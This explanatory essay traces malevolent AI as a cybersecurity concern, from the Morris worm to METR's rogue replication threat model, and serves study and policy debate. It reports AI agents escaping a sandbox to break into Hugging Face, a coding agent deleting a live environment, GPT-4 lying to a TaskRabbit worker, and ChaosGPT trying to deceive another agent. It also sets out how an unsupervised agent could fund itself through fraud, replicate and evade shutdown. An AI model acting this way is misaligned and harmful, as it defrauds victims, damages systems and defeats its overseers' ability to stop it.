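# Malevolent AI systems as a long-term cybersecurity concern

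## What a malevolent AI system would be, and how it differs from a hacker who uses AI

A malevolent AI system is an AI system that pursues a harmful goal with no person steering it. The idea comes from computer security and from research on AI risk. If a criminal uses an AI chatbot to help him break into a shop's website and steal card numbers, the thefts stop when the police arrest him. But if he had set up a program that finds shops, breaks into their websites and copies the card numbers by itself, on computers he rents under a false name, the thefts would continue after his arrest.

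"Malevolent" describes what an AI system does, whether or not it feels anything. Researchers have had a definition of malevolent AI since 2016, but for years such a system looked remote. It looks less remote now that criminals leave long stretches of an attack to AI. In November 2026, Google claimed to have caught the first fully automated AI attack, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. But hackers set up that attack and chose its purpose, so it differs from a program that keeps going after the hackers behind it are arrested.

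### The basic terms

Malware is software written to do harm on other people's computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. An exploit is a working way to abuse a flaw in software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, and so have had zero days to repair, or an exploit for such a flaw. The threat actor is whoever is behind an attack.

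A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system such as a chatbot. Its weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them and strong enough computers can run the model. Companies keep the weights of many of the strongest models on servers they control, and customers send requests through accounts that the companies can close. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the company that published them can't take them back.

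A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal on its own. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus an execution loop and tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. That software is called the harness, and it also supplies memory and instructions. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it away from everything else. Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended.

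### Four cases, from help with a break-in to a system nobody controls

In an assisted attack, a person runs the attack and uses AI for parts of it. A criminal attacking a shop's website might ask the AI for a convincing email to the owner, or for code he can't write himself. He decides what to do between these steps, so the attack pauses whenever he stops working.

In a delegated attack, a person sets the goal and can stop the attack, while AI carries out most or all of the steps. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes a shift in this direction, as criminals go from asking AI for help with single tasks to deploying systems that plan and execute several stages. In a particularly clear example from the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the full instructions of an agent that tried to use their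 online decoy, which posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the agent was designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval as it scanned for targets, exploited flaws, stole passwords, installed software that mines cryptocurrency, and reinfected machines that had been cleaned. The decoy never executed the attacker's tools, so the instructions show what the agent was meant to do but not how well it would have worked.

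A released system has a harmful goal given to it by a person who no longer directs it or cannot stop it. He may have released it deliberately, or he may have died, lost the password or gone to prison. A delegated attack becomes a released system when its operator gives up or loses control, even if the software stays the same, and a shop under attack couldn't tell the difference. The Symantec agent's operators meant it to run on other people's AI services, which would make this change easier. Because the victims would be paying for the computing, the criminal's failure to pay his own bills wouldn't by itself shut the system down.

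A rogue system operates outside anyone's control, though nobody intended it to. An example would be a security firm's test agent that gets out of its sandbox and keeps going. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such systems, draws a similar distinction. It defines malicious use as a human threat actor using AI as a tool, and loss of control as a case in which the AI system itself is the threat actor, so far as the term applies. Systems that someone deliberately releases to do harm don't fit neatly into either category, because a person chose the harm but nobody directs it any longer.

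Assisted and delegated attacks do not count as malevolent AI, no matter how much of the work the AI does, because a person directs them. A released system always counts. A rogue system counts only if its goal is harmful, which excludes more rogue systems than one might expect.

### A harmful goal, or harmful means to an innocent one

AI systems can do real damage while pursuing goals that nobody would object to. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, where a coding agent was supposed to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, and the service was down for 13 hours. Chocron and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company tells an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people.

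The best-known case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Werner's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* calls such agents "not malicious by design". He argues that the agent treated a live company as a problem to solve, as its training had taught it to treat a benchmark. Werner is a consultant at the security vendor Trend Micro and was writing an opinion piece, not an investigation, but his distinction holds up.

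The damage to Hugging Face was the same whether the system's goal was innocent or harmful, but the goal matters a great deal for predicting what such a system will do next. A system with an innocent goal has no reason to break in once its task is finished or a permitted route is easier, and its makers may be able to fix the problem with a stronger sandbox or narrower instructions. A system whose goal is theft or destruction has no permitted route to that goal. So when an agent breaks into something without being asked, that is good evidence that AI can carry out attacks and sometimes uses harmful means to complete ordinary tasks, but weak evidence that the agent has a harmful goal.

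The line between rogue and malevolent systems blurs in one case. Bollinger and colleagues describe a "power-seeking agent" that escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money to serve some other goal. Harm is a side effect, so the system is strictly rogue rather than malevolent. But if it spends months breaking into computers to keep itself running, its harmless underlying goal no longer helps predict its behaviour, and defenders may as well treat that goal as harmful.

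### What changes when no person is steering

| | Human attacker | AI system that nobody steers |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by punishment | Fear of prison or fines holds some people back | There is nobody to imprison; courts can only reach the people who built or released it |
| Attribution | The trail leads to a person or a group | The trail may lead to a developer or an account, but to nobody who is giving orders |
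| Negotiation | The attacker can take a payment and stop | No person can promise that it will stop |
| Labour cost | Wages, or the attacker's own hours | Computing time, which theft can shift to the victims |
| Off switch | The attacker can call it off | Only whoever controls the machines or the access to the model can cut it off |
| When the attack ends | With success, boredom, arrest or an empty bank account | When it meets its goal, if the goal has an end point, or when defenders remove every copy |

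Labour cost changes as soon as a criminal delegates the attack to an AI, but the other rows in the table change only when no person is behind the attack.

Punishment can still work on the companies that build AI systems. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Werner similarly argues that a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with loosened constraints and fails to contain it has made three decisions and has to answer for all of them. The prospect of being held responsible may well make AI companies more careful, but it does little to deter a stranger who releases a system anonymously.

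*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should deter AI systems directly, because the people behind an AI agent may be dead, penniless or out of a court's reach, and even careful owners cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. On this argument, a competent system will avoid conduct that brings a sanction if the sanction would get in the way of its goal. The law would need to know which AI was responsible, so the paper proposes a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI, that holds property and can lose it. This scheme could plausibly discipline agents that do business in the open. But a released system running on stolen computers has no lawful property to lose, and taking those computers away would only stop it, not deter it.

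Attribution is more complicated than the table suggests, because agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, as Chocron and colleagues point out. In their account, the difficulty is that the evidence is split: the victim sees the attack but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model has logs for every account but no quick way to find the right one. Hugging Face detected and contained its intruder while OpenAI was separately investigating odd behaviour in its own test, and the two learned that they had the same problem only when their investigations converged. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asking the hosting company to search its logs for that content. They acknowledge that this method doesn't cover an agent running an open-weight model on its operator's own machines, since there is no hosting company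 to ask.

Even a successful trace may answer only part of the question. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with AI-initiated cyber operations between states, separates the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not answer the others. A rogue system may have a clearly identifiable maker but no commander. Bollinger and colleagues note that investigators would have no associates, ideology or private messages to work from. They would have the system's lineage, meaning the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the setting in which it ran. This lineage is easiest to trace early on and becomes harder to trace as the system moves to machines of its own.

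### The objection that software has no intentions

Calling an AI system a "threat actor" seems to assume, without argument, that it has motives, because the term was made for people such as spies and gangs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI. The researchers, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, question the evidence for scheming without dismissing the danger. They compare this research to work in the 1970s, when researchers believed that chimpanzees were signing sentences until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar wishful thinking in how people interpret experiments where a model is instructed both to finish a task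 and to shut itself down, and wavers. They point out that a model might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

The usual reply is that defenders need to know only what a system will do, not what it wants. Bollinger and colleagues concede that the term "threat actor" risks giving software human traits, but they keep it as shared vocabulary. They borrow a profiling method from security analysts that sorts an attack into adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. The method relies on what an analyst can observe, so it suits an attacker whose inner workings are opaque. Arbel and colleagues similarly use "goal" to mean that a system behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular state of affairs, without claiming that the system is conscious.

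This reply is partly right, but predictions need evidence too. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster and will break a rival's knees on stage. The performance reveals little about the actor's own desires, and it doesn't predict what the actor will do outside that play. Someone who says that a system has a harmful goal is predicting that its behaviour will carry over to situations where nobody has observed it yet. Defenders in the middle of an incident can make that prediction fairly safely, since the system has been breaking into machines all week and will probably break into the next one. Predicting behaviour on the open internet from a staged laboratory scenario requires a much larger extrapolation.

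### Capability, goal and survival

Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability, the ability to do something, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. An AI system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing how, or know how and never try. For malevolent AI, the capability question is whether a system can carry out attacks alone, and the propensity question is whether it would have a harmful goal. A third question is whether it could keep running after people tried to stop it.

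Evidence about a system's capability, goal or survival is little help in judging the other two. Google's automated attack and the design that Symantec captured are evidence about capability, but people supplied the goal in both. The Hugging Face break-in is also evidence about capability, and about how an ordinary assignment can turn into an intrusion, but Hugging Face contained it. A person gives a released system its goal, so the doubt is mostly about whether the system can survive. For a rogue system, the goal is the hardest part to establish.

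## 1988 to 2018: self-spreading programs and the first case for the concern

Programmers were losing control of their programs long before anyone connected an AI model to the internet. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin. He soon noticed that it was reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected. It spread to thousands of computers, and he had no way to shut it down himself. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help.

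### Four worms and what stopped them

According to GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, the first reports came in at 9 p.m., and by early morning the worm was on thousands of machines (GAO, 1989). It spread through flaws in two common programs, one that routed mail and one that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited a feature that let people move between trusted computers without typing one. The worm destroyed no files and stole no data, so the harm was mostly lost computing and staff time. Experts told GAO that, with a few changes, the program could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks while altering them.

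The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the 60,000 then connected, but that figure has a weak basis. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the worm's victims, still gives it in its own history. According to GAO, someone reportedly got it by taking an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected and applying that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

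Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted patches for both flaws by late the next night, and by Friday evening most sites were clean. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, explains that the program could get back into a patched computer only from a still-infected machine that the computer trusted. But more than a month later, several vendors reportedly still hadn't supplied fixes. One large vendor told GAO that a single fix required about 12 patches, because the company sold several kinds of computer running several versions of the same operating system. Many sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from news about the patches.

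Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, had a much narrower purpose. It sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm's makers couldn't direct it once it was inside and had to write its instructions in advance. It exploited four zero-day vulnerabilities. It also spread from Natanz to tens of thousands of other computers, but did little there because its makers had limited the sabotage to one arrangement of industrial equipment. Although Stuxnet was not an AI system, it resembled a released one in that it carried out a harmful task where nobody could direct it.

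In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. It used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted much of the spread almost by accident when he registered a web address he had found in the code. The worm checked that address before spreading and stopped if it got an answer. NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, followed in June. The attackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it wiped computers at companies as far away as the Danish shipping line Maersk. NotPetya used the same leaked exploit, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and could use them to log in to patched computers.

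So patching alone wasn't always enough. But the four worms' main weakness was that each carried a fixed set of methods. Once defenders had analyzed a copy, they knew everything it could do, and every patch, changed password or severed connection permanently removed one of its options. None of the worms could look for a new flaw after defenders fixed the old one. Researchers only began building worms that can do this, by writing their own attacks, in the 2020s.

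### Bostrom and Yampolskiy put a name to the danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "artificial intelligence hazard" in *Information hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways in which information can do harm. He classed worms and viruses as risks from information systems and put AI in a separate category. He defined an AI hazard as a computer-related risk that comes mainly from how well the program thinks rather than from any machinery it controls at the start. He contrasted this with a "robot hazard", such as a self-driving vehicle armed with missiles that it can launch on its own initiative. A superintelligent program that can only exchange text with its keepers would be an AI hazard, because it might talk or hack its way out and then get people or robots to act for it. Bostrom added that an AI would have to be very advanced before its own ingenuity posed a significant threat.

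Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, linked worms and AI again. His *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012) is mostly about how to confine a superintelligent AI. But in a passage that he quoted again in later papers, he imagines giving real intelligence to viruses, spyware and worms, which he calls hazardous software. He calls the result "hazardous intelligent software" and writes that the consequences "unquestionably would be disastrous".

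Yampolskiy writes "unquestionably" but doesn't argue for the claim in this passage. He points out that software already runs stock trading, nuclear plants and traffic lights, so one serious flaw could hurt millions of people. This explains why malware can be so harmful, but not what intelligence would add to it. The history of worms suggests an answer he could have given. An intelligent worm might find another way in after the first was patched, and defenders who had taken one copy apart would no longer know what the next copy would do.

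### Eight ways for an AI system to become dangerous

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous by timing and cause. The danger can enter before or after the system is put to use, and it can come from someone's intent to harm, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings, or the system's changes to itself. Together these make eight pathways, shown here with one of his examples for each.

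| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds software to penetrate networks and disrupt infrastructure | A hacker flips one sign in the objective of a system meant to cure cancer, and it tries to maximise the number of cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | The system misinterprets a spoken command and acts on it |
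| Environment | Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial life receive a signal containing a complete AI, which turns out to be unfriendly | A cosmic ray flips the single bit that keeps the system friendly |
| Independently | A system that improves itself during development acquires goals of its own | A superhuman system passes every test for years, then takes over |

Yampolskiy put the alien signal in the same grid as the military cyber weapon because he wanted to cover every path. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that he included paths regardless of how likely they were or how much damage they would do. He thought the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely. He also admitted that the grid's boundaries are blurry, because a harmful property can enter at both stages, and "before"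 and "after" deployment hardly mean anything for a system that keeps rewriting itself.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used Yampolskiy's grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes because the grid was simple, comprehensive and much cited. Its example of the pathway "on purpose, after deployment" is a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. That example belongs there, but so does a system that someone releases and can no longer stop. The grid classifies how a system became dangerous but not whether anyone still controls it, so it can't separate malevolent AI systems from criminals with good tools.

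Yampolskiy ranked deliberate malice as the most dangerous cause and the hardest to defend against, mainly because a malicious designer can also build in all the other kinds of fault. If so, the worst system someone could make on purpose is at least as bad as the worst that could arise by accident, provided that the malicious designer is as capable as the careless one. But a gang of criminals has much less money and talent than a large AI company. Careless designers may also be far more common than malicious ones, and the argument covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show where most of the harm will come from.

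Yampolskiy also used the possibility of deliberate malice to answer critics of AI safety research, who had argued that the supposed dangers were side effects of particular designs and might never appear in the systems people actually built. He replied that this objection doesn't apply to a system somebody designs to be dangerous. He was right about the system's goal, which a malicious designer can choose. But malicious intent doesn't make a system capable, so his reply shouldn't persuade a critic who doubts that anyone can build an AI capable of great harm.

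He thought that once AI was widespread, people could do little to defend against deliberate misuse. The possible exception was a benevolent superintelligence that came first and prevented malevolent ones, but he expected that solution to fail. He wanted governments to make it a crime to create malevolent AI on purpose, though he foresaw that lawmakers would have trouble distinguishing a malevolent AI from a more effective military weapon. He noted that an AI built by the Islamic State to enforce sharia might look malevolent in the West, and that an AI built by the West to enforce liberal democracy might look malevolent to the Islamic State.

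### How to create a malevolent AI

The following year Yampolskiy pursued the deliberate case with Federico Pistono, an independent researcher. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) opened by comparing AI safety with computer security, where researchers publish ways to break into systems as well as ways to protect them, and defenders learn from both. AI safety researchers had published hundreds of papers on how to make a safe machine but, as far as the two knew, none on how to make a malevolent one. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, a version for general readers published in The Conversation, Yampolskiy compared the work to a medical researcher's study of how diseases spread.

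They listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try it:

- militaries, governments, and corporations seeking a monopoly by illegal means
- villains who want to take over the world
- criminal hackers, and other criminals who want a "proxy" to take the risk and the blame
- doomsday cults, depressed people seeking "suicide by AI", and psychopaths who want a place in history
- people who deny that AI is risky and set out to prove it, and unethical AI safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding

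Pistono and Yampolskiy's recipe for building such a system is to do the opposite of the standard safety advice. The designers connect the system to the internet without testing it, let it read everything, including people's personal data, and give it goals without checking for side effects. They also put it in charge of power stations, nuclear weapons or financial markets. Pistono and Yampolskiy remark that designers who are merely ill-informed could make the same choices, which may be the paper's most practical observation. The coding agent behind the AWS outage, for example, had access to a live system, though nobody there was trying to build anything malevolent.

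Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss two conditions at greater length, the absence of oversight and secret source code. They favour a global board of experts that would review research proposals and hold back any project that might lead to a general AI able to outdo people in every field. Anyone who wanted a malevolent AI would therefore try to keep such a board from forming. They could spread doubt about the dangers, as others had done about climate change, or bribe one small country to stay out of the treaty. Secret source code lets a group hide what it is making from outsiders. Pistono and Yampolskiy call the existence of proprietary software itself unethical because it raises the danger to humanity.

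But they acknowledge that open code causes a problem for their argument. If anyone can read and change the code of a safe AI, people who could never have built one may be able to turn it into a malevolent one. They say it is unclear how to prevent this. They lean towards openness because, historically, more people have wanted to repair software than to do damage with it, though they concede that terrorists and criminals often find new flaws. They also welcomed the founding of OpenAI, whose agents would break into Hugging Face ten years later, as "a promising step in the right direction".

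The difficulty is probably worse for modern AI models than for the software they had in mind. Programmers can often find flaws in ordinary code by reading it, but reading a model's weights reveals much less about what the model will do, so defenders gain less from openness. But someone who wants to change the model's behaviour can simply train it further.

### Testing the argument

Pistono and Yampolskiy never set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it can take roughly this form:

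1. In computer security, publishing how attacks work helps defenders more than attackers.
2. The same would be true of malevolent AI.
3. Some people would want to build such a system.
4. Some of them would succeed, more easily where nobody oversees the project and the code is secret.
5. The system could do far more harm than ordinary malware, and people would struggle to stop it.
6. So researchers should study and publish how someone might build one before anyone does.

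The Morris worm is decent support for premise 1. According to Reynolds, teams beat it by isolating a specimen, analysing it, and sharing news of the patches by phone and email. But WannaCry spread through a flaw Microsoft had already fixed, on computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Publishing an attack helps only if a fix exists and people use it. Pistono and Yampolskiy seem to accept this, because they withheld any details that would be useful to wrongdoers, weren't obvious, and couldn't be fixed quickly, and they asked colleagues to publish solutions before problems.

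Premise 2 is much weaker. An exploit abuses a flaw in an existing program, and the program's maintainers can fix it. In 2016 there was no malevolent AI to study and no maintainer to notify, so warning that doomsday cults might want such an AI didn't help anyone fix a flaw.

Premise 3 is easy to accept because people already write malware on purpose. But most of the candidates on the list would want a system they could aim and switch off, since an army wants to win, a company wants a monopoly and a thief wants money. Only the cults, the suicidal and perhaps the psychopaths have an obvious use for a system that nobody can stop. The criminal looking for a proxy falls in between, because he has a reason to keep his distance from the system but presumably still wants the proceeds.

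The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. The paper contains no explanation of how a group could get from bad intentions to a working system, no estimate of when that might become possible, and no experiment. Doing the opposite of the safety advice makes a capable system more dangerous, but it doesn't turn a weak system into a capable one. Pistono and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If the thesis is true, a brilliant malevolent AI is possible in principle, but that doesn't establish whether a particular cult or gang could build one.

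They make a better argument almost in passing, when they imagine an "off the shelf" superintelligence to which the buyer adds his own goals. A criminal would then only need access to a powerful general-purpose system that somebody else had built for ordinary customers. Nobody sells a superintelligence, but the argument has aged well because in a delegated attack, hackers supply the goal and a general-purpose AI carries out most of the attack.

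For premise 5, they describe harms ranging from seizing money and computers to exterminating humanity. They expected a malevolent AI to hide for as long as it could. It might rent out its services to companies, set up corporations whose employees didn't know who they were working for, buy laws through lobbying, or set governments against one another with false information. They thought it would use weapons only as a last resort, because armies are hard to hide. These scenarios all assume that the system can out-plan people for years, which is the claim that needed support. They say even less about how the AI would survive. They write that its makers would "no doubt" give it a sophisticated module for defending itself, but don't describe how that might work.

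The conclusion in step 6 doesn't follow from the published case. That case does support the more modest conclusion that AI researchers should plan for malicious users as well as honest mistakes.

### Critics who thought the worry premature

Reactions were mixed. SiliconANGLE's *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016) likened such a system to "a computer virus on steroids" but noted that there were no known cases. The best-known statement of the opposing view came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, who in 2015 had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy acknowledged in The Conversation that many researchers doubted intelligent machines could pose any danger. By his count, only about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers were working full-time on how multi-skilled AI systems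 might fail.

The critics had a strong case about the state of the technology in 2016, and Yampolskiy didn't really dispute it. He wrote in the same article that existing systems were good only at the specific tasks people assigned to them. He and Ng disagreed about whether to prepare for something that might be decades away. Yampolskiy and Pistono offered no forecast, so sceptics had little to check and could reasonably reply "not yet".

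The reviewer in Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* objected instead that people had already done, or threatened to do, all of the paper's worst scenarios to each other, such as coups, engineered germs and nuclear war. The reviewer concluded that we had nothing to fear from machines that we shouldn't already fear from ourselves. This is a fair criticism of the list of harms, but it misses the problem of control. A government can threaten, bargain with or arrest the people behind a coup, but those methods don't work if an AI system carries out the coup with nobody directing it.

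### A hacking tournament and a report on human misuse

While Pistono and Yampolskiy were imagining a malevolent AI, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was testing whether machines could hack. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computer systems attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove that it could exploit them, and repair its own copies before its rivals could exploit them. Mayhem, built by a company called ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize. It then entered a hacking contest against human teams at the same venue and came last.

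The contest provided evidence about capability, which the 2016 paper lacked. The machines also went beyond all four worms by finding new flaws as they ran, so a patch against one exploit didn't stop them. But DARPA had made sure that nothing could escape. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest, and exploits for it were useless against ordinary computers. The machines couldn't choose what to attack or why. DARPA wanted faster defence, since human experts often took months to find and repair a flaw.

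*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) did more than the malevolent-AI papers to bring the subject into mainstream policy debate. Its 26 authors, from universities, think tanks and AI laboratories including OpenAI, focused on what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI. They expected it to make existing attacks cheaper. For example, a fraudster can write only so many convincing, personalized emails by hand, and AI could remove that limit. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that would be harder to trace.

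Brundage and colleagues also drew on computer security, but they borrowed specific practices. They recommended that developers hire people to attack their systems before release, and that researchers report flaws privately so there is time to fix them. They also addressed openness, which Pistono and Yampolskiy had not resolved, suggesting that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it and share the riskiest results only with people they trust. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and people are behind the attacks they describe.

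## 2023 and 2024: what an AI system would need to keep running without an operator

In April 2023 a user of a free program called Auto-GPT told an AI agent to destroy humanity and posted a video of the attempt. Pistono and Yampolskiy had warned about more or less this seven years earlier, but the agent achieved almost nothing. Researchers were by then working out what a more capable agent would need to keep running without an operator. It would have to find money and computing power, and make new copies of itself faster than people shut down the old ones.

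### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT was an early harness that had a language model break the user's goal into smaller tasks and work through them one at a time. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT was a modified version that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It could browse the web, save and read files, run code and talk to other agents. The user described its character as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it the goals of destroying humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos, manipulating people and becoming immortal. The user also switched on "continuous mode", so it would keep running until it had finished.

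Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes ChaosGPT, which began by googling the most destructive weapons. It found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract people interested in such weapons. It started a second agent to do more research on weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the agent and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to Google. It concluded that it would need more power before it could have a nuclear weapon, and it chose to get that power by manipulating people on Twitter, within the law. When Vice wrote about it, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

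A harmful goal took only a few sentences to write, and a freely available harness was enough to keep an agent working on it. But ChaosGPT could not turn search results into steps that would advance its goal. It could find out that nuclear weapons are destructive, but it could not work out how to obtain one.

ChaosGPT's failure is weak evidence about later systems, because it came from one run of a model that was already a generation behind. Someone could put a better model into the same harness with the same goals, and the result would depend on the model. ChaosGPT is also little evidence about whether an AI system would develop such goals unprompted, since the user had cast it as a villain. It was a feeble attack that the user had delegated, and it was never out of control, because the user could close the program and OpenAI could close the account.

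### Autonomous replication and adaptation

A month before ChaosGPT, OpenAI described more careful tests in the safety report that accompanied GPT-4. ARC Evals, which later became the independent non-profit METR, had examined early versions of the model to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources, and found it ineffective at this. The tests are mostly remembered for one episode in which GPT-4, with a researcher's help, messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to have the worker solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

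In July 2023, ARC Evals named the underlying idea autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which is an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to new problems it meets "in the wild", meaning outside a test. The Morris worm could copy itself but not adapt. An agent with all three abilities could pay for its own computers and switch methods when one stopped working. Since software is easy to copy, a single such agent could become thousands or millions. ARC Evals also argued that once a system was capable of ARA, developers would find it much harder to put a limit on what it could do, because it could keep acquiring tools and skills after testing ended.

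For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the group built four simple agents from language models and gave them 12 tasks that an agent would probably face on the way to ARA. The tasks ranged from searching a computer's files for a password to tricking a chosen person into handing over login details. Some dealt directly with copying, such as writing another language-model agent or writing a script to relaunch the agent whenever its machine restarted. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers judged them far from capable of ARA but would not extend that judgement to the next generation of models.

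These tests covered the components separately. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that ARC Evals never had an agent attempt the whole process from beginning to end. The results could therefore mislead in either direction. An agent might pass all 12 tasks and still lose track when it had to do them in sequence over several weeks, or it might fail one and find a way round it. The results also depended on how much effort the testers put in. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes two or three hours spent improving the prompt alone, and says the last three tasks hardly seemed worth the time or money because success was so unlikely. ARC Evals called the work a pilot study in its announcement, *ARC Evals new report*.

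People soon used the term for slightly different things. Anthropic's version gave more weight to attack skills, and was measured by whether a model could make real progress towards gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving without anyone's help. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, later divided the ability into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computers and staying there for a long time. They found no credible threat from the models they tested in 2025.

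### The rogue replication threat model

An AI system needs far more to keep a copy of itself running than to make one. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR tried to trace the whole process. They use "rogue" for any agent that no person controls, whether somebody released it on purpose or it got loose by accident.

The scenario starts when a capable model gets out of its developer's control. A company might publish the weights, thieves might steal them, or the model might copy itself elsewhere. Some of the resulting agents then end up without an operator, perhaps because a user started one with instructions to look after itself.

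Such an agent needs computers to run on. It can't walk into a bank or sign a contract under its own name, so METR looked at whether sellers' checks on their customers would stop it. METR thought basic identity checks probably wouldn't. It also estimated that video game graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

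An AI system without an operator would also need an income. METR's main example was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and persuade an employee to send them a payment. METR estimated that rogue agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that market. The FBI counted about $2.9 billion in reported losses from this kind of fraud in 2023. Five percent of that is roughly $145 million, so METR's estimate implies a market somewhat larger than the reported losses. The 5% share is an assumption. Human gangs already compete for this money, and banks would presumably react to a sudden rise in fraud.

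The agents use their income to buy more computing power, run more copies, and earn more. METR considered populations of agents that could do the work of thousands or millions of people.

By then the authorities would want to shut the rogue agents down. METR thought this would be hard because the agents could spread across many small, concealed sites, so closing one would leave the others running. After talking to specialists, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes concluded that the agents could probably keep most of these sites hidden if they competently used existing methods of staying anonymous.

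The last step is harm. The agents cause some of it by funding themselves through fraud. The larger worry is that a large population of them might use its resources to do things such as attack infrastructure or help make weapons.

METR found no decisive barrier anywhere in this sequence, meaning that three people looked for an obstacle that would definitely stop rogue agents and didn't find one. This leaves open how likely the agents are to get past all the obstacles that might stop them. The argument about shutdown also depends heavily on the word "competently". Human criminals know about anonymity too, and the police catch many of them through small mistakes.

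### An illustrative budget

These invented numbers illustrate the growth step. Suppose one copy of an agent rents a computer for $2 an hour, or $48 a day, and earns $60 a day, leaving $12 a day. To start a second copy, it needs a month's rent in advance, which is 30 × $48 = $1,440. Saving that takes $1,440 ÷ $12 = 120 days.

If every copy keeps doing the same, there are four after 240 days and eight after 360. This growth is slow, but it is very sensitive to income, because the agent can save only what remains after paying rent.

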